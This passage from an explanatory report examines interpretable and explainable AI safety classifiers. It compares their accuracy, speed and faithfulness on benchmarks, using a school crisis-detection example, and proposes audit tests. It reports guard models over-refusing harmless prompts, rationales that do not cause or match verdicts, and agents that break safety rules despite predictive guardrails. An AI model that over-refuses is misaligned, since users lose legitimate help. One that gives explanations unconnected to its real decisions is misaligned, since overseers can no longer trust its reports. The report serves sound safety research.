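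The formula's output also depends on what the two models write. Twenty online workers rated harms from the trees and judged the harmful effect plausible in only 54.4% of their ratings. One tree omitted physical harm to babies, even though the prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months. An auditor can see that the entry is missing, but not why the 8-billion-parameter model left it out.

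### Accuracy against older guard models

*SafetyAnalyst* reports an average F1 of 81.2, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, an opaque guard model from 2024, and 81.6 for GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that the developers prompted to classify. SafetyAnalyst compares less favourably on individual test sets.

| Test set | Prompts | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
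| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary prompts | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| Average weighted by number of prompts | 17,159 | 81.2 | 71.7 | 81.6 |

WildGuard leads SafetyAnalyst on four of the six sets, including the adversarial prompts, which are worded to get past a safeguard. SafetyAnalyst has the higher average because it did better on SORRY-Bench, which contains 55% of the prompts. WildGuard did badly there partly because it failed on some languages, such as Tamil and Marathi. If each set counted equally, WildGuard would average 87.0 and SafetyAnalyst 86.6.

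A bigger flaw in the average is that only WildGuardTest contains safe prompts, so a classifier cannot raise a false alarm on the other four sets, which hold 90% of the prompts. A rule that flagged every message would score 100 on those four sets and average at least 89.8 overall, more than any model in the comparison. A school that chose its safeguard by this average could end up with one that sends harmless essay questions to the counsellor.

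On a set with only unsafe prompts, precision is always 100%, so sensitivity can be worked out from F1:

sensitivity = F1 / (2 − F1)

SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 blunt, hand-written prompts on highly dangerous topics. SafetyAnalyst, the readable safeguard, caught about 80% of them, and WildGuard, the opaque one, caught 99%. On SORRY-Bench, SafetyAnalyst caught about 61% of the hazards, compared with 41% for WildGuard and 64% for GPT-4.

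Writing the tree also takes time. SafetyAnalyst needed 6.12 seconds per prompt, about 28 times as long as the 0.22 seconds WildGuard needed on the same hardware. Running the two tree-writing models in parallel would halve SafetyAnalyst's time. A pause of three to six seconds would be annoying if the safeguard had to approve each reply before a student received it, but an alert to a counsellor can wait that long. The tutor's 10,000 messages a month would need about 17 hours of computing, which a single machine can handle.

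### Guard models of 2025 and 2026

The opaque models in that comparison date from 2023 and 2024. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on the WildGuard prompts in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*. Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.90, NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3.5 had 0.85 and Llama Guard 4 had 0.74. SafetyAnalyst's F1 on the ordinary and adversarial prompts together must lie between its two separate scores, and is probably near 0.86. That would make it about as accurate as Nemotron 3.5 and less accurate than Qwen3Guard. The scores come from different test runs, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 means little.

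The difference in speed has grown. Nemotron 3.5 classified short texts in about 33 milliseconds on average, roughly a hundredth of the time SafetyAnalyst takes even if its two models run in parallel. Nemotron 3.5 can also write out reasons, but this takes longer, and Singh and colleagues found that it did not consistently raise F1.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, avoids some of the problems with SafetyAnalyst's average. It gives equal weight to three test sets, all of which contain safe prompts. One, ToxicChat, consists of real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. Another, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts. Artificial Analysis reports sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as F1, and advises clinical and child-safety products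 to put sensitivity first, especially for the harms specific to their field. The benchmark includes no classifier that is interpretable by design, so it does not measure how much performance is lost by making a classifier readable.

Prompts in these test sets are mostly labeled by whether they request or contain something harmful. "You can delete my essay notes after Friday" does neither, so an annotator would label it safe, and a guard model with a perfect score would let it through. A high F1 on WildGuardTest is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will detect a student at risk.

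Results from real use are rarer. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are opaque models that screen conversations with Claude, mainly for help with weapons of mass destruction. The first version, from early 2025, raised the share of real conversations that ended in a refusal by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and a fortyfold reduction in compute compared with Anthropic's own baseline classifier. Much of the saving comes from running a low-compute check on every exchange and a larger classifier only on the suspicious ones. A refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5 refusals in the tutor's 10,000 messages, compared with about 200 false alarms at 98% specificity. Requests for help with weapons are much rarer and more distinctive than signs of distress, so a crisis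 classifier may not be able to match that figure, but any readable competitor in this field would still have to come close to it.

### Marking the words behind a verdict

LEG (lightweight explainable guardrail) gives an auditor less to examine than SafetyAnalyst does, but it is much faster. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes how LEG returns a verdict and the words that explain it. In the prompt "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", it marks "hack", "steal" and "personal data". The largest version has 304 million parameters, about a twenty-fifth as many as a typical guard model.

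A network converts each word of the prompt into a list of numbers that reflects the word's context. One small classifier uses a weighted average of these lists to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. Another uses each word's list separately to predict whether the word should be marked. To train the second classifier, Islam and Surdeanu used examples of marked words from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For every prompt, they asked the model one question that assumed the prompt was safe and another that assumed it was unsafe. They kept the words it marked only if its answer contradicted the false assumption.

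The same network was trained with and without the word classifier, so comparing the two measures the effect of adding explanations directly. The table gives F1 for the largest version, first with the word classifier and then without it.

| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.5 / 87.4 | 79.0 / 76.7 | 70.0 / 61.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6 / 81.5 | 87.7 / 87.1 | 61.7 / 59.3 |
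| ToxicChat | 78.0 / 75.8 | 67.5 / 66.3 | 78.6 / 74.5 |

The version of LEG with explanations did at least as well as the version without them in all nine comparisons, although some of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. When a smaller model with 86 million parameters was used, the version with explanations did worse in four of the nine, once by almost 8 points. LEG also came close to much larger opaque models. On WildGuardMix, for example, it scored 87.7 and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard scored 88.9.

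LEG may stay accurate because the words it marks do not determine its verdict, which comes from the weighted average. The marks are a second output of the same network, so they can in principle disagree with the verdict. LEG therefore does not meet the definition of "interpretable by design" used here.

To test whether LEG's verdicts depend on the words it marks, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words it had marked most confidently and ran the classifier again. When LEG was trained and tested on Aegis 2.0 prompts, F1 fell from 87.8 to 66.1 after one masked word and to 37.8 after three. They conclude that the explanations are faithful. But the masked words are usually the dangerous ones. A question about making explosives is no longer dangerous without the word "explosives", so any competent classifier would change its verdict, whatever words it had marked. On WildGuardMix, masking three words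 lowered F1 only from 88.0 to 77.7, so for most of those prompts the verdict did not depend on the marked words alone.

Islam and Surdeanu also report that the words LEG marks score far better than those marked by LIME and SHAP, two common post-hoc methods that estimate how much each word contributed to a verdict. They scored all three methods by agreement with GPT-4o-mini's word lists, so the result shows that LEG marks the words GPT-4o-mini would mark. LEG learned from such lists, whereas LIME and SHAP are designed to identify the words the classifier used, which may be different.

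Marked words can save time for a counsellor reviewing an alert, since they show which sentence needs attention. They help little when the classifier misses a message it should have flagged. No single word in the message about the essay notes is dangerous, and an auditor who found nothing marked would learn only that LEG had not reacted to any word.

### A safety bit inside the model

Some safeguards are part of the model that writes the reply, so any readable element has to be built into that model. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) inserted a module halfway through the layers of a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The module computes a number from the prompt and converts it to a single bit, which is 1 (safe) if the number is above zero and 0 (unsafe) otherwise. The later layers receive this bit along with the rest of the computation,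 and training makes the reply depend on it.

Feng and colleagues did that training in two stages. They first taught the module to tell 18,000 safe prompts from 18,000 unsafe ones. They then gave the model pairs of examples that shared the same harmless prompt. One example paired a bit of 1 with a helpful answer, and the other paired a bit of 0 with a refusal. Since only the bit could predict the response, the model had to learn that the bit determines whether it answers or refuses.

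The bit controls the model's behaviour well. With the bit fixed at 0, the model refused every prompt in XSTest. With the bit fixed at 1, it answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts and refused 39.0% of the unsafe ones, much like the original model (94.8% and 42.0%). An auditor can use the bit to distinguish two of the failures described earlier. If the model answered a dangerous prompt and the bit was 1, the module did not detect the hazard. If the bit was 0, the module detected the hazard but the later layers did not produce a refusal.

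The module classifies prompts poorly on its own. When it set the bit itself, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32.8% of the harmless ones. It refused about 168 of the 250 harmless prompts, including "How can I kill a Python process?" If refusals count as alarms, the model's F1 on XSTest is about 0.70, compared with 0.90 for Qwen3Guard and 0.62 for a rule that flags everything.

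The likely cause is the training data. The safe prompts were everyday instructions from one dataset and the unsafe ones came from another, so the module probably saw words like "kill" almost only in unsafe prompts. Testing on held-out prompts from the same two sources did not reveal the problem, because the module separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly. The bit could not have revealed it either, because it is 0 whether the module reacted to a threat or only to a word.

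The change also lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 36.1% to 24.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same helpful answers lowered it only to 33.6%, so most of the loss seems to come from the new module and the training that went with it. This would be a serious drawback in a mathematics tutor. Feng and colleagues expect more varied training data to help, but they tested only this one small model, so the loss in a larger one is unknown.

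### Classifiers built from named features

The inputs to the regression on Chinese device descriptions had no names, and a sparse autoencoder offers a way to provide names. It is a network that rewrites a model's activations as many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. If a classifier used features such as "farewells" and "giving away possessions", an auditor could read its weights the way Caruana's team read the pneumonia graphs.

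Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested how accurate such classifiers are on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to identifying basketball players. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods that work directly on the raw activations. To keep the comparison fair, they chose whichever method did best on validation data and then tested it on new examples, both with and without the feature-based classifiers among the options.

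With plenty of data, the engineer would have chosen the feature-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower when it was an option. It gave no consistent benefit when examples were few or classes were very uneven. Compared directly with plain logistic regression, it did no better when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance in language.

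Other results are more favourable to feature-based classifiers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Bricken and colleagues built classifiers for text about biological weapons. The feature-based classifiers were competitive with plain probes and could transfer well to other languages, but they were more complicated and more easily disrupted by changes in format. The paper also cites a 2024 post by Kantamneni's team, which found that they had advantages with very small or corrupted datasets. The team's later, wider comparison found no such advantage on average.

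Heindrich and colleagues studied whether a model detects that a question cannot be answered from the text provided. The best single features were about 0.8 accurate on the kind of data used to find them, and plain probes were about 0.9 accurate. Both were erratic on other kinds of questions. In some cases a feature that worked well existed, but the usual search had picked a different one. Studies disagree partly because they allow different numbers of features. A single named feature is very easy to read but about ten points less accurate than a probe here, while using 128 features loses less accuracy but takes much longer to review.

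In an experiment relevant to repairing classifiers, Kantamneni and colleagues took eight-feature classifiers that had done badly on unfamiliar data and had one language model describe each feature. A second model, OpenAI's o1, then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. For a classifier meant to detect the phrase "living room", o1 ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC on unfamiliar data for two of the three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. These are small gains on simple tasks, but they came from reading the classifier and removing the less relevant features. None of the 113 tasks involved messages from people in distress.

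### What the scores say about the price of readability

In these results, the loss in performance depends on how much of the decision passes through the readable part. LEG's marked words do not determine the verdict, and marking them did not reduce accuracy in its largest version. SafetyAnalyst's tree contains everything the formula uses, and the main drawback is slower classification, with some loss of accuracy on some test sets. Feng and colleagues forced the choice between answering and refusing through a single bit, and the model lost both accuracy and general ability. Three designs are too few to establish a rule, and the false alarms in the single-bit design may come from poor training data. But when a vendor says that explanations do not reduce performance, a buyer should ask whether the verdict depends on the explanation.

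Under the condition from the theoretical argument, the share of misses that audits would have to repair depends heavily on the test set. On SimpleSafetyTests, SafetyAnalyst missed about 20 prompts and WildGuard missed 1, so audits would have to repair 95% of SafetyAnalyst's misses for it to match WildGuard. On SORRY-Bench, SafetyAnalyst missed about 39% of the prompts and GPT-4 about 36%, and repairing about 9% of SafetyAnalyst's misses would be enough to match GPT-4. SafetyAnalyst outperforms WildGuard on that set without any repairs. A school could apply the condition to its own figures, but it would first need a labelled set of its students' messages, including indirect ones.

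It would also need the share of misses that audits repair, which benchmark scores don't measure. F1, sensitivity and response time describe a classifier's verdicts, and two classifiers with identical verdicts have identical scores even if only one comes with a list of reasons. *SafetyAnalyst* explains how an operator could raise the weight on deception to reclassify the phishing prompt, but reports no trial in which people used the tree to diagnose and correct failures. The living-room experiment comes closest to such a trial, but a language model did the reading instead of a person.

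## Tests of whether written reasons match the decision

When a guard model writes its reasons in ordinary language, an auditor can read them much more easily than 28 weights or a list of named features. A counsellor could read the reasons for a missed message in a few seconds. But these reasons only help with diagnosis if they match what the guard actually did, and several teams tested that in 2026.

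### How a reasoning guard reaches a verdict

A reasoning guard receives a message, often with a written policy, and generates a rationale before its verdict. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the rationale is part of the guard's input when it produces the word "safe" or "unsafe". The rationale can therefore influence the verdict, but is not guaranteed to.

GuardReasoner, which developers of newer guards usually try to beat, writes out its reasoning before deciding whether a request is harmful, whether the model refused it and whether the response is harmful. Its developers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the reasoning in its training examples. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version with 8 billion parameters writes about 269 tokens of reasoning per input and takes 792 milliseconds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons before giving its verdict.

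To test how much rationales add to accuracy, Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner further in two versions, one with rationales and one with verdicts alone. At 8 billion parameters, the mean F1 was 83.6 with rationales and 83.0 without. At 3 billion, it was 82.8 with rationales and 83.0 without. A guard can therefore stop writing rationales and still give verdicts of about the same quality, so an auditor can't assume that a verdict depended on the rationale above it. The comparison doesn't show what rationales contribute to training, because both versions had already learned from them.

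### What can be wrong with a rationale

Suppose the school's policy requires the guard to flag direct and indirect signs of risk, and the guard lets the message about the essay notes through. If the rationale is that the policy covers only explicit threats, the guard has misapplied the policy, and clearer wording may help. If the rationale includes the possibility that the student is saying goodbye and the verdict is still "safe", the verdict does not follow from the reasons. The school could send every such mismatch to a counsellor.

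A rationale that didn't cause the verdict is harder to notice. The guard might apply the policy sensibly in its rationale and conclude that the student is probably dropping the course, even though it would have returned "safe" whatever it wrote, perhaps because the message contains no alarming words. If the school then added a line about dropped courses to its policy, the next rationale would change but the verdict would not.

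An auditor can read a rationale to check whether it applies the policy and supports the verdict, but needs an experiment to find out whether it caused the verdict. SafetyAnalyst avoids this problem in its last step by using a formula to compute the verdict, which a reasoning guard does not do.

Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023, before these guards existed, that a model's written chain of thought can seem plausible to people without reflecting the basis of its answer. The developers of three of the guards below cite that finding.

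### Scoring the match between policy, rationale and verdict

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, measure what they call policy execution consistency. It combines policy grounding, the degree to which the rationale applies the policy correctly, with decision entailment, the degree to which the verdict follows from the rationale. A separate language model acts as judge and scores both:

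consistency = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. On the ten-point entailment scale, 10 means that the verdict follows completely from the rationale, and 1 to 3 means that the two contradict each other. Wang and colleagues call a contradiction under-enforcement when the rationale describes a harm but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement when the rationale describes no harm but the verdict is "unsafe". For a crisis safeguard, under-enforcement would mean missing a student in crisis, and over-enforcement would mean a false alarm. Clinicians have seen a similar mismatch in a health chatbot, which named a danger in its explanation but did not account for it in its advice.

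Both kinds of mismatch occurred in a guard that Wang and colleagues trained on rationales with standard methods. To reduce these mismatches, they had a large model, DeepSeek-R1, write rationales for messages with known labels, and kept only those that scored well for consistency. They then identified which attention heads (parts of a model that carry information from one position in a text to another) matter most for writing the rationale, and which matter most for giving the verdict. The two groups were partly distinct, which is one way a guard could write a rationale that doesn't match its verdict. A further round of training kept the activity of both groups close to the pattern found in consistent examples.

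The finished 7-billion-parameter guard averaged 9.39 for consistency on prompts, compared with 8.02 for the general-purpose model it started from, and F1 rose from 69.9 to 81.6. The average doesn't show how often the rationale and verdict disagree. A 9.39 could come from small inconsistencies in every rationale, or from perfect scores on about 93 of every 100 messages and the lowest possible score on the rest. A school would want to know which, because only in the second case would some of the guard's reasons completely contradict its verdicts.

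The scores are also imprecise. Wang and colleagues report 8.02 for the starting model in one comparison and 8.39 in another, with the same F1 in both, so a difference of a few tenths may mean nothing. The judge also lowers the entailment score when the rationale overlooks a type of harm, though this has little to do with whether the verdict follows from the rationale.

Another version of the guard, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, had a higher consistency score (9.65) but a lower F1 (80.7). Training can therefore make rationales and verdicts agree more closely without making the verdicts more accurate. A guard that chose its verdict first and then wrote a rationale to match would also get a perfect entailment score, so a high score does not prove that the rationale caused the verdict.

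Consistency is still useful for choosing which cases to review. When Wang and colleagues grouped messages by consistency, the less consistent groups also had lower F1. A mismatch is therefore a sign that the verdict may be wrong, and a school could look for mismatches automatically without knowing the right answers.

### Arguing both readings

DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct verdict before it wrote ConsisGuard's training rationales, so each one justifies an answer fixed in advance. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, criticise this practice because it does not teach a guard to explore other readings. Their guard, ARBITER, writes the strongest harmless reading of a message, then the strongest harmful one, and then a comparison. It then names the winning reading in one word and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also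 lists the phrases that make the message unsafe. ARBITER was trained on reasoning that its own base model wrote without being given the correct verdict.

This format could help diagnose a wrong decision on the message about the essay notes. If the harmful reading never mentions a farewell, the guard missed the hint. If the reading mentions one but the comparison rejects that reading, the guard detected the hint and gave it too little weight. A school would have to retrain ARBITER first, though, because its instructions define "unsafe" as requesting or encouraging harmful actions, and the student does neither.

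Two people read ARBITER's reasoning for 200 test messages. The comparison's conclusion matched the final verdict in about 85% of cases, so relying on it would have misled an auditor about the verdict in roughly one case in seven. The one-word winner matched the verdict in 99.5% of cases, so nearly all the mismatches arose between the comparison and the winner. ARBITER has only 40 tokens for the comparison, so some comparisons may end before they reach a conclusion.

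The comparison reached the right answer in about 80% of the 200 cases. The error rates that Islam and colleagues report for the whole test set imply that the verdict would be right for about 86% of messages in an equal mix of safe and unsafe ones. If the verdict simply followed the comparison, the two figures would be about the same, so some correct verdicts must have had another basis.

Islam and colleagues tested the listed phrases for faithfulness by deleting them from messages that ARBITER had correctly flagged. They deleted the first phrase, the first two, the first three or all of them, and each time recorded the probability that the guard then gave to "unsafe". The table shows the averages for the three versions of ARBITER, each tested on the same kind of data it was trained on.

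| Training and test data | Nothing deleted | One phrase | Two phrases | Three phrases | All phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The average drop in probability, the usual measure of faithfulness in such tests, was positive in every setting. But the test has the same weakness as the masking test for LEG, since any good classifier should react when the dangerous words are removed. Islam and colleagues report no control that deletes the same number of other words. On WildGuardMix, the guard still leaned slightly towards "unsafe" after losing every phrase it had listed, so the list left out part of the basis for its verdicts.

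The deletions also changed only the message. Nobody rewrote the comparison, which an auditor would read first, so the test does not show whether the verdict depends on it. When ARBITER misses a hazard, its list contains only the words "safe prompt", so there is nothing to delete.

### Explanations written after the decision

Reasoning before every verdict is slow. In one test, ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per message, about ten times as long as a guard that gave its verdict directly. Some newer guards therefore decide first and write an explanation only on request.

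REALGUARD reasons without words, feeding its internal state back in as the next input for at most six rounds instead of choosing a token at each step. Liu and colleagues trained it by replacing GuardReasoner's written rationales with these internal states, starting with the rationale for the request and ending with the one for the response. The largest version uses 1.6 rounds on average and takes 57 milliseconds, roughly a fourteenth of GuardReasoner's time.

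When an auditor wants an explanation, a second, smaller model writes one from the conversation and the guard's internal states. Liu and colleagues trained this second model, without changing the guard, to reproduce shortened versions of the original rationales. For the largest guard, a large language model judged 87.7% of the explanations acceptable. People who checked 386 explanations agreed with the judge on about 95% of them.

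Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the second model that received the conversation but none of the guard's internal states. The judge found 83.75% of its explanations acceptable, about four percentage points less than with the internal states. The internal states therefore contain something useful, but the model can write most of its acceptable explanations from the conversation alone.

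The judge was told to accept an explanation if it fitted the conversation and gave enough support for a judgement, and did not have to consider what had caused the guard's verdict. A second test measured whether a reader could work out the correct label from the explanation, rather than the guard's own verdict. An explanation that supported the correct label would therefore score well even if the guard had decided the opposite. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness for review "does not establish causal faithfulness".

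They also report a case in which REALGUARD failed. A user asked whether "digoxen" is fatal, apparently meaning the heart drug digoxin, and an assistant replied that it is not. The guard wrongly passed the reply as harmless, with the explanation that it gave factual information without negative implications. An auditor who knows the drug can see that this is wrong, but can't tell from the explanation whether the misspelling, a lack of medical knowledge or something else caused the failure. Each cause would need a different repair.

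LR-GUARD applies a similar idea to ARBITER. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, replace ARBITER's three written stages with 32 special tokens that a reader cannot interpret. Eight stand in for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and sixteen for the comparison. The guard processes them all in one pass, without generating anything in between. It is 19.4 times faster than ARBITER with one message at a time (about 0.5 seconds against 9.8) and 10.9 times faster with 50 at once. Its F1 on WildGuardMix is almost the same, at 88.9 against ARBITER's 89.1.

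On request, an add-on to the same model turns each stage back into text. It was trained to reproduce the text that ARBITER had written. One person checked 100 reconstructions and found that all three stages kept ARBITER's meaning in 72 of them. The reconstructed comparison agreed with LR-GUARD's own verdict in 85. The 72 measures how well the text imitates ARBITER, which may have reached its verdict on different grounds from LR-GUARD.

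Better evidence shows that the special tokens influence the verdict. Islam and colleagues replaced the activations at those tokens with activations from another message that the guard had classified correctly. Confidence in the correct verdict rose on average when the other message had the same label and generally fell when it had the opposite label. However, the tokens may carry little more than "this looks unsafe", and the experiment does not show that the reconstructed sentences describe what the tokens contain.

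In all these designs, the explanation cannot have caused the verdict, because the guard never receives it as input. A developer that offers the explanation as proof of why its safeguard missed a crisis is offering one model's account of another model's decision. As audit evidence, the explanation is a suggestion about what to test next. A plausible suggestion can save an auditor time, and the operator can still log the verdict as a fact. But a school that asks for an explanation months later also needs the same version of the guard, since a newer version would explain its own reading of the message.

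### When the content of a warning makes little difference

Text can also change a decision regardless of its content. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this from agents, language models that carry out tasks by taking actions in software or a simulated home. Some agents have a predictive guardrail, in which a model writes a forecast of an action's results before the agent carries it out. The study examined whether agents use the content of these forecasts.

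In one arrangement, the agent could consult a forecast and then decide what to do. In another, a bad forecast blocked the action until the agent proposed a safer one. Blocking raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score for following safety rules in office-style software tasks from 72.5 to 78.3 but lowered its task completion from 89.8 to 85.2. Across the models tested, blocking used about six times as many tokens per task as having no forecast. When forecasts were only advice, the four models changed their planned action after consulting one in 88 to 95% of cases. By a separate count, safety improved in at most 20% of cases.

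Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the forecasts in five ways to test whether the agents relied on their content. Safety gains could persist even when the forecast was no longer valid. Agents also broke safety rules later in the task when given forecasts that had been verified by trying the action in an isolated copy of the environment. Any warning may make an agent more hesitant, which could explain the gains. An agent that does less also has fewer chances to break a rule, so task completion should be reported with every safety score.

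If a reasoning guard's F1 rises after a developer adds rationales, that is weak evidence that the content of the rationales helped. The developer would also have to show that scrambled rationales do not raise F1 as much.

### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor can find out whether a guard uses its policy by changing the policy. The guard classifies the same messages twice, once under a policy that counts indirect hints as a risk and once under a policy that expressly permits them. Its verdicts should change on messages with indirect hints but not on ordinary homework questions. A third run with the original policy reworded shows how much verdicts vary when the meaning stays the same. The test requires only the guard's outputs and permission to supply a policy. Sadhu and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found that a guard usually cited the right clause, yet barely changed its verdict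 when they swapped that clause for a permissive one. A school that got the same result would know that rewriting its policy would not fix the guard.

Some guards don't allow this check. ARBITER was trained with one fixed definition of "unsafe", so a new definition would take it outside its training. Wang and colleagues describe the policy as an input to ConsisGuard, but their printed usage template has no place to list the risk categories it tells the guard to follow.

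To test the rationale itself, the auditor stops the guard just before its verdict, edits the rationale and lets the guard continue. Suppose an auditor has 50 messages that the guard wrongly passed. In each rationale, the auditor replaces the reason for passing the message with a statement that the student may be saying goodbye. In a second run, the auditor replaces the original reason with irrelevant text of the same length. If 40 verdicts change with the new reason and 6 with the irrelevant text, the content of the rationale affects the verdict. If the numbers are 40 and 38, the guard is reacting to the interruption and edit, whatever the new text says. The auditor needs either the guard's weights or a service that lets users supply the beginning of the guard's output, so a school that buys a finished product usually can't run this test itself.

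Even a clear result shows only that the guard's rationale affects its verdict, not why the guard produced that rationale. If the guard wrote "the student is dropping the course" because it failed to detect the hint, the edit shows that a better rationale would have led to the correct verdict, but it doesn't reveal that the missed hint caused the error.

The test that requires the least access to the guard is to change the message and run it again. For a flagged message, the auditor deletes the phrases that the guard cited and, in a separate run, the same number of other words, then compares the verdicts. For a missed message, the auditor makes the hint gradually more explicit, from "I won't need them" to "I won't be here to need them", and notes where the verdict changes. This shows how explicit a hint must be before the guard flags it, whether or not the guard's written reasons are faithful.

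The auditor can test explanations written on request by repeating Liu and colleagues' comparison, in which another model is given the message and the verdict and asked for an explanation. If reviewers find that explanation just as convincing, they have learned little about the guard from its own explanation. If no edit to a rationale changes the verdict, the reason for the failure is in the guard's activations and weights.

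## Experiments inside the model on why a hazard was missed

An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for signs that the model detected a hazard, and can change the activations to see whether the output improves. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) did both for medical triage, the task of identifying patients who need urgent attention.

The researchers gave two small language models 400 short cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous. A physician on the team wrote half of the cases, covering 18 kinds of hazard from anaphylaxis to privacy concerns. Only two of the hazards concerned suicide risk. The other half were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers prompted each model to help a care coordinator by saying whether there was a hazard and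 what to do about it. A program then searched the reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day" and counted the hazard as detected if it found one.

By this count, Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs designed to be interpretable, detected 51 (35%). Basu and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen's activations, and the best one had an AUROC of 0.982. They subtract 45% from 98.2% and call the difference of 53 points a "knowledge-action gap". If they are right, Qwen's activations contained information about most of the hazards it missed, and the model failed to use that information in its responses.

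### How large the gap is

The subtraction mixes two different quantities, since sensitivity depends on a threshold and AUROC does not. The probe's accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It was right in 96.25% of 400 cases, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe would have detected 129 of 144, or 90%.

However, the 45% figure for Qwen is too low, because the program accepted "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider", a natural way to advise a care coordinator. Its list also omitted "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example. With a refined version of the program, Qwen's measured sensitivity is 73%, with 39 missed hazards instead of 79. The gap in sensitivity between probe and model is then 17 to 27 points.

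Some of that gap may exist because the probe trained on 320 labelled cases at a time and could learn what these physicians count as a hazard, while Qwen had only a short prompt. The hazards include 37 cases about privacy or taking prescribed medicines, where a sensible reply might not recommend urgent care.

The mix of cases also helped the probe. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUROC of

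(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = 0.83

Basu and colleagues report how the two language models did on each half of the data, but not how the probe did. The probe's overall score still limits how badly it could have done on either half. The data contain 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 670 of them wrongly. The physician-written cases make up 8,976 of the pairs. Even if all the mistakes were among those pairs, the probe ranked about 92% of them correctly, so it did more than identify the source. The real messages, which most resemble a clinic's inbox, make up only 2,256 pairs, so the same calculation shows only that the probe ranked at least about 70% of them correctly.

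Much of what the probe detected may be vocabulary. A probe at the earliest layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, already had an AUROC of 0.96. A classifier using only word counts might have done nearly as well, as one did when compared with Sadhu and colleagues' compliance probe on unfamiliar data, but Basu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), raises a more basic objection to calling this knowledge. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses that information at all. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

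### Editing named concepts

Changing a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its output, is called steering. Steerling-8B should make this easy because it has a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which the model's computation is meant to pass. Just before the model chooses its words, the bottleneck splits the activations into three parts:

activations = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

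Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model with about 33,000 known concepts, which have names, about 100,000 concepts that it developed during training, and a residual for whatever remains. The score of each possible next word is the sum of the contributions from these three parts, so an auditor can calculate exactly how much a named concept added to the score of "ambulance".

As in SafetyAnalyst, that calculation covers only the last step, and an opaque network supplies its inputs. The residual also carries whatever the concepts don't capture from the original activations, so unnamed information can still reach the output.

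For each case, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, leaving the case itself out of the comparison. They replaced those activations with fixed values between 0 and 1. A value of 0, which switched the hazard-related concepts off, worked best. On the physician-written cases, it corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference between switching off hazard-related and random concepts was not statistically significant.

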